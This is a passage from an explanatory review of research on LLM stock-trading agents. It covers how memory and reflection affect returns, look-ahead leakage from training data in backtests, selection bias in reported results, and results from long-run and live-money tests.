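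Those nine models and Step-3.5-Flash also traded from January 2024 to 10 April 2026 with names and dates hidden. Five of the ten beat the index, which gained 36.9%. The best, Qwen3.6-Plus, earned 85.3%. Zhu and colleagues split the returns into three parts: overall market movement, the agent's preference for certain kinds of stock (such as volatile stocks or recent winners), and the choice of individual stocks beyond that. The table shows four of the ten agents. The parts are averages over several runs and appear to be sums of daily returns without compounding, so the totals differ from the headline figures.

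| Model | Total | Individual choices | Kinds of stock | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3% | −0.7% | +29.2% | +41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8% | +0.2% | +16.6% | +35.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9% | −14.9% | +11.8% | +40.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7% | −77.8% | +22.0% | +32.1% |

Of the ten models, only Claude Opus 4.7 did not lose money on its individual choices, and those choices added almost nothing. Removing the names can therefore eliminate one false source of profit and still leave a backtest that makes the agent look better than it is. Conventional prediction models, trained on price data up to 2022 and given no information about later events, did about as well. The best of the 18 earned 86.6%, with a maximum drawdown of 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen3.6-Plus.

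### Hiding the future from an agent with a memory

Prices are fairly easy to mask, but FinMem and FinAgent depend on news, which is harder. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) describes software that replaces "Apple" and related names such as "iPhone" and "Tim Cook". A story can still identify a company without naming it. For example, only a few carmakers could have recalled two million cars over their self-driving software. Numbers can also give a company away, since size and industry together identify most of the largest ones, so *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) rescaled all the financial figures in a test where a model ranked S&P 500 companies.

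Masking also removes knowledge that a trader could legitimately have used. Anyone trading in 2024 knew that Kweichow Moutai was a large and profitable distiller. An agent that does badly when the company is given an alias may lack skill, or it may just lack that background. Telling the agent to ignore later events would preserve the background, and *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) tests this among other remedies. However, Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting study in which instructions not to use outside knowledge failed.

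Information about later events can also leak from the model's training data into the memory store. In FinMem, the model summarizes each headline and explains each price move, and the software stores the text under the simulated date. A model trained on text about Tesla's slide may emphasize details in an October 2022 headline that later proved important, yet the entry would look like a neutral summary from that month. Replacing the trading model with one that has an earlier training cutoff would not help, since the new model would still receive the old one's summaries.

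Under the rule for dating entries, an entry becomes available only after the cutoff of the model that wrote it, because that model counts as one of the entry's inputs. A clean backtest would therefore start after the cutoffs of all the models that write or read the memory, which leaves little data. In the ClassAlloc tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had only eight months of data after its cutoff, and the clean period starts over with each newer model.

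## Whether memory and reflection improve returns

An agent's good return may come from its memory, from the language model's own judgment, or from a market that happened to suit it. Comparing the agent with a passive benchmark such as buy and hold shows whether the whole agent does better, but measuring the effect of memory requires running the same agent without it. If buy and hold earns 10%, the agent 8%, and the agent without its memory 5%, then memory adds 3 percentage points, but the investor would still have done better with buy and hold. Most published tests compare the whole agent only with a passive benchmark.

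### FinMem against buy and hold

Yu and colleagues tested FinMem on five stocks from 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023 and averaged five runs for each. The table includes an agent that sells every day because, on their summed measure of return, it would earn exactly the negative of buy and hold's return. "Single-stream memory" is the *Generative Agents* design, which they adapted to trading for comparison with FinMem.

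| Stock | Buy and hold | Sell every day | Single-stream memory | FinMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −18.6% | +18.6% | +13.5% | +61.8% |
| Netflix | +35.5% | −35.5% | +32.0% | +36.4% |
| Amazon | −10.8% | +10.8% | −13.9% | +4.9% |
| Microsoft | +14.7% | −14.7% | −18.1% | +23.3% |
| Coinbase | −30.0% | +30.0% | +3.5% | +35.0% |

FinMem beat buy and hold on all five stocks, but for each stock Yu and colleagues reported only the best result from three risk settings. The best setting was the adaptive one for four stocks and the risk-seeking one for Microsoft.

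Picking the best of three settings can inflate the result a lot. If the settings were equally good and luck spread their results with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best would come out about 17 points too high on average. FinMem's lead over buy and hold was smaller than that on Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft. The real spread may have been wider, since the three settings ended 74 points apart in the shorter Tesla test. Yu and colleagues also report that FinMem's advantage over the next-best strategy is statistically significant, but they ran that test on the winning setting, so it doesn't account for the selection.

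A second reason for caution is that the model may well have known from its training data whether each stock would end the period higher or lower. The "sell every day" column suggests that a trader who knew only this, and held one position throughout, would have come within 9 points of FinMem on Netflix, Microsoft and Coinbase and beaten it on Amazon. Only FinMem's Tesla return also required good timing.

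FinMem also beat the agent with single-stream memory on every stock, but the layers may not be the reason. That agent also lacked the adaptive attitude to risk, and FinMem had the benefit of the best-of-three choice. Yu and colleagues did not run FinMem without a memory. The closest version they ran retrieved a single entry from each layer, and it still earned most of what the standard version did.

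### The same test with other models

The long-run study by Li and colleagues, published in 2025 and presented at the KDD conference in August 2026, is the most thorough attempt to answer the first question. Their testing framework, FINSABER, covers 2004 to 2024, charges commissions, and includes companies that were later delisted. They first reran FinMem over its original test period with two newer OpenAI models.

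| Stock | Buy and hold | FinMem, GPT-4o-mini | FinMem, GPT-4o | FinMem as first reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5% | +19.9% | +5.3% | +61.8% |
| Netflix | +43.1% | +32.5% | +16.2% | +36.4% |
| Amazon | −13.3% | +2.8% | −20.1% | +4.9% |
| Microsoft | +21.2% | −7.1% | +12.8% | +23.3% |

On Tesla, FinMem still beat buy and hold, by 40 points with one model and 26 with the other. On Netflix and Microsoft it trailed buy and hold with both models, and on Amazon the result depended on the model. The larger model did worse on three of the four stocks.

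The rerun changed the rules, so the drop from 61.8% to 19.9% or 5.3% does not measure only how inflated the first figure was. In FINSABER an agent can own a stock or stay out of it but cannot bet against it, which removes one of FinMem's main sources of profit on a falling stock. FINSABER also subtracts commissions, compounds returns instead of summing them, and retrieves three entries per layer where Yu and colleagues used five. The rerun does show that FinMem loses its lead on stocks that rose when the model changes and ordinary trading rules apply.

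Li and colleagues also argue that two more months were enough to spoil FinMem's results. FinMem had a reported gain of 23.3% on Microsoft up to April 2023, but lost 22.0% between 5 October 2022 and 10 June 2023. The two extra months can't explain most of that difference. By FINSABER's own buy-and-hold figures, Microsoft shares rose about 9% in those two months, so an agent that bet against them throughout would have lost roughly 9%, not 45 points. The figures for the longer period come from a different run of the program, in the FinCon paper, where FinMem was one of the competitors. The comparison is therefore better evidence that FinMem's results vary between runs and set-ups than that they fade after April 2023.

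### Twenty years and a fairer choice of stocks

Li and colleagues then tested the same four stocks from 2004, or from when they were first listed, to the start of 2024. They used overlapping two-year windows, each with up to three earlier years for training. On Tesla, FinMem's average annual return was 42.2%, against 37.8% for buy and hold, with Sharpe ratios of 0.64 and 0.63. On Netflix, FinMem earned 12.6% a year, against 23.9% for buy and hold.

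Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft are a biased sample because researchers picked them after they had succeeded, which an investor in 2004 could not have foreseen. For the main test, Li and colleagues drew up a new list each year from the companies in the S&P 500 at the time. One method picked five at random, another picked the five with the strongest recent price rises, a third used volatility, and a fourth used a rule from FinCon. Each agent traded every selected stock separately for a year, and the results are averages.

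| | Five random stocks: annual return | Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |
| ARIMA | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |

ARIMA is a decades-old statistical method that forecasts a price from its past values, without news or a language model. Its Sharpe ratio was higher than both agents' in both columns. FinMem earned nothing on random stocks over two decades, while holding them earned 6.7% a year. FinAgent had the highest return on recent winners, but its Sharpe ratio was low, probably because a few large gains pulled up the average.

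Li and colleagues found statistically significant differences between buy and hold and each of the two agents (p ≤ 0.012). Stocks in the same year tend to move together, so the true p-values are probably higher, but the gap for FinMem on random stocks is large enough to remain significant after a substantial correction.

The agents lost to buy and hold even though the models' training data covered nearly the whole test period. This makes the result more convincing, because the overlap should have helped them, much as knowledge of the future helped the agents in *Profit Mirage* before the cutoff.

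Li and colleagues also estimated each agent's alpha, the return not explained by market exposure. Among recent winners, FinMem captured about half of the market's moves (a beta of 0.52) and had an alpha of −1.3% a year. FinAgent's alpha was +6.6%, but with a 35% chance of arising by luck. FinMem also traded far more, and commissions took five to nine times as large a share as they did for FinAgent. An agent that is in the market half the time and pays commissions to enter and leave will usually trail one that stays invested, unless its timing is good.

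### Cautious when prices rise, exposed when they fall

FINSABER also classifies each year as rising if the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, falling if it lost at least 20%, and sideways otherwise. The Sharpe ratios below are averages over the selection methods.

| | Rising years | Falling years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents are too cautious when taking risk is profitable and too aggressive when it loses money. The first half of that conclusion is well supported, and it fits the agents' low beta and the cautious rules they tend to write for themselves.

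The finding about falling markets rests on much less evidence. Between 2004 and 2024, only 2008 clearly meets the definition of a falling year, so the finding may describe a single financial crisis. The index lost almost 20% in 2022, but it just missed the threshold when measured from the first trading day to the last. Negative Sharpe ratios are also hard to compare, because when two accounts lose the same amount, the steadier one has the worse ratio. A 10% loss gives a ratio of −0.5 at 20% volatility and −1 at 10% volatility. The drawdown charts do show FinMem losing almost 75% on the tractor maker Deere during the crisis, but they compare it with the S&P 500, which fell about 50%, rather than with holding Deere.

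The evidence is fairly clear that FinMem and FinAgent, as published, do not reliably beat holding the shares over long periods and across ordinary stocks. The test used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a stronger model might do better. It also provides little evidence about long memories, because each one-year trial began with at most two earlier years of data. Li and colleagues tested only complete agents, so memory could still help an agent that fails for other reasons, such as overtrading.

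### Adding memory to the same agent

Few experiments test a trading agent with and without memory while keeping the rest of it the same. Zhang and colleagues tested FinAgent in stages, but every version retrieved past news, so the results are better evidence about reflection than about memory. The full FinAgent trailed buy and hold in FINSABER, so the gains from its parts did not give it a lasting advantage.

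*AEL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a portfolio agent that learns how to use its memory. The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and divides money among ten US stocks from seven industries. Its memory contains records of single decisions, general patterns that the software distills from them, and a few firm rules that go straight into the prompt.

Unusually, the software can read this memory in five ways, ranging from retrieving nothing to retrieving nearly everything. It keeps a running score for each and tends to use those that have preceded good results, but still tries the others occasionally. The model also writes reflections on why recent decisions went well or badly, and the software adds the latest one to the next prompt. If all the ways perform poorly, the model can design a new one.

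Xu and colleagues trained the agent on 140 decision periods, used 40 more to choose among its learned settings, and tested it on the last 28. They ran each version five times. The figures are annualized Sharpe ratios with the standard deviation across runs.

| Version | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Model without memory | 1.35 ± 1.03 |
| With memory | 1.68 ± 0.96 |
| With memory and reflection | 2.13 ± 0.47 |
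| Equal weights, no model | 0.70 |
| Weights by recent price rises, no model | 1.44 |

The averages rise at each step, but the runs overlap heavily. Xu and colleagues report that a gap like the one between the complete agent and the version without memory would arise by chance about 18% of the time. For the complete agent and the version with memory alone, the figure is 38%. Applying the same test to the first step, from no memory to memory, gives about 60%. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take around 140 runs of each version. Xu and colleagues ran only five of each, although 140 would have cost less than $800 in total, at about $2.80 per run.

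More runs would reduce the uncertainty from differences between runs, but all five runs traded the same 28 periods, so repeating them could not show whether the memory would have helped in a different week. The Sharpe ratio calculation uses four periods a day, which implies that the test lasted about seven trading days. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 6 for seven days. Two versions of an agent that trade the same stocks in the same week share much of this noise, so the differences between them are more reliable than the ratios themselves.

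The complete agent's Sharpe ratio of 2.13 is also partly a result of selection. Xu and colleagues tested four optional features and two other ways of assigning credit to parts of the agent. All six lowered the Sharpe ratio, to between 0.41 and 1.49, so the researchers left the features off. The 2.13 is therefore the best of seven configurations tested on the same seven days, a problem FinMem also has.

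### What the reflections contributed

Xu and colleagues tested whether the content of the reflections mattered by giving the model a reflection from another point in the same run, similar in length and style but about different events. The Sharpe ratio fell from 2.13 to 1.54, lower than with no reflections at all. They call this the cleanest evidence that the content matters, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

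Even if the improvement is real, the lessons in the reflections may not be the cause, because reflections also pass on market data. The model that writes them receives industry returns, market volatility and the correlations between stocks, none of which the software gives directly to the model that makes the trades. This data is fresh when a reflection is timely and stale when it is misplaced. FinAgent's tests have the same weakness. Giving the trading model the data without the written diagnosis would show how much the diagnosis adds.

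In another set of runs, which is more relevant to FinMem, Xu and colleagues kept the reflections but had the software read the memory in a fixed way, as most trading agents do.

| Retrieval, with reflections | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 1.41 |
| The most relevant entries, shortened | 1.44 |
| Recent entries only | 1.31 |
| Many entries from all levels | 0.92 |
| Nearly everything in full | 0.78 |

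The best fixed retrieval method did about as well as retrieving nothing, and retrieving a lot was clearly worse on average. The samples are small and come from the same seven days, and some of the figures may come from only three runs. Taken at face value, the results don't support always retrieving in the same way. They are also consistent with the MemTrial experiments, in which several learning agents, including FinMem, earned about as much as the same model without memory.

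Adding memory can make results worse. In the same test, the adapted version of Reflexion averaged −0.59, far below the agent without memory. ExpeL averaged 0.76, but one run scored 4.58 and the other four averaged −0.20, so a test with only that one run would have made it look very successful.

### A synthetic market and a memory without a language model

Memory made little difference in one experiment from May 2026. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) compared a strategy with and without memory over 120 decisions in a simulated market of three invented assets. With memory, the return rose from 42.3% to 42.7%, the Sharpe ratio rose from 7.70 to 7.88, and the maximum drawdown fell from 2.5% to 2.2%.

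But this comparison did not involve a language model. The strategy follows fixed rules, and its "memory" is a rule that reduces positions after recent losses, rejected orders or risk warnings and increases them slightly after steady gains. It stores no news and writes no lessons. Xue describes it as deliberately conservative and meant to show that the testing software can measure memory as a separate component. The market was also easy enough that following recent price trends alone earned 42.6%, which left little for memory to add. The figures are averages over only three simulated markets, and in a larger set of 30 the same strategy's returns varied by about 6 points from one market to the next. The 0.4-point gain is therefore almost no evidence for or against memory in agents like FinMem.

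Another of Xue's experiments is closer to the question, though it was designed to study how models respond to risk controls. Five language models made 52 weekly decisions on the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether, and software cut or blocked any trade that broke its limits. The prompt then included a record of recent interventions, failed orders and trading costs, with a summary covering up to a year. Xue ran each model with the true record, with invented values in the same format, and with no record.

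| Model | True record | Invented record | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −23.2% | −30.6% | −31.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8% | −20.9% | −24.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −12.5% | −27.4% | −30.6% |
| GLM-5 | −30.6% | −30.5% | −29.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −16.9% | −27.4% | −26.6% |

The invented record is a good control because it also makes the prompt longer and more cautious. The average return was −22.8% with the true record, −27.4% with the invented one and −28.5% with no record. The true record helped three models and hurt two, a split that chance would often produce, and each model was run only once per condition.

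The details don't suggest a simple mechanism either. Gemini responded most strongly to the true record, proposing much smaller positions by the end of the test, closer to what the limits allowed, but it lost more than without the record. The record improved Kimi's returns the most, although Kimi's late positions were slightly larger than without it. Xue concludes that such feedback affects how well a model respects its limits more consistently than it affects returns. All fifteen runs lost money, while a simple rule-based strategy gained 1.5% over the latest 52 weekly decisions on the same assets.

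### Why the results disagree

The studies use "memory" to mean quite different things. In AEL it is a store of past decisions with several ways of reading it, in Xue's simulated market it is a rule about position size, and in the weekly test it is a log of interventions. A gain or failure with one kind of memory is therefore weak evidence about the others.

These studies also measure different sources of random variation. AEL's five runs show how much the model's answers vary in one market. Xue's simulated markets show how much the market varies for one fixed strategy. FINSABER covers many stocks and years but compares only whole agents. None of these experiments varies both the model's answers and the market while switching the memory on and off.

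Market direction probably explains some of the disagreement too. In AEL, about 47% of periods were profitable both with and without memory. The improvement came from the worst periods, where the complete agent's losses were 42% smaller than those of the model without memory. Xue's overlay likewise works by shrinking positions after trouble. A memory that mainly makes an agent more careful will look useful in a test with a sharp fall, but will look harmful to returns in a long rise. AEL's test week included a turn from falling to rising prices, while FINSABER's two decades consisted mostly of years when caution reduced returns.

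Memory and reflection can work very well when the agent reliably finds out whether it was right. Xu and colleagues tried the same method on sorting customer-support tickets into eight categories, where each ticket has a correct answer. Accuracy was 51% without memory, 71% with memory and 84% with memory and reflection, with standard deviations between runs of 4 points or less. In another test, on news articles, one way of reading the memory worked best throughout, and reflection added nothing. In trading, feedback is much noisier and the best way to use the past may change.

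A better test would run FinMem twice in FINSABER, once with its memory store and once with only the day's news, prices and company reports in the prompt. Suppose the difference between the two versions' yearly returns on a single stock varies randomly with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Testing five stocks a year for 20 years would give 100 comparisons, enough to detect a true effect of about 4 points a year if the comparisons are independent. The test would not be expensive, since FinMem's calls to the language model cost about $32 in one of FINSABER's selections. The models' training data would cover much of the test period, so a positive result would need confirmation on later data, but finding no effect under such favorable conditions would be informative.

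### Trading with real money

Live contests avoid some of the problems of backtests because the models can't have seen the prices in training. The best-known is Alpha Arena, which the startup Nof1 launched in October 2025. It gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four, from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, had lost about 30% to 63%. A follow-up round later that year moved to US stocks.

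These results provide almost no evidence about the effect of memory. The models in the first round received the same instructions and the same kind of numerical data, such as prices, indicators and the state of their accounts, and none had a layered store of news and lessons like FinMem's. Even if they had all had one, the contest's ranking would not show its effect, because there would be no model without it for comparison.

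The real-money test was also short. Over two and a half weeks, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is between 4 and 5, and each model had only one account, so even the ranking may depend heavily on luck. A contest could help show whether memory improves returns by entering every model with and without its memory store and running several accounts of each version for a year or more.
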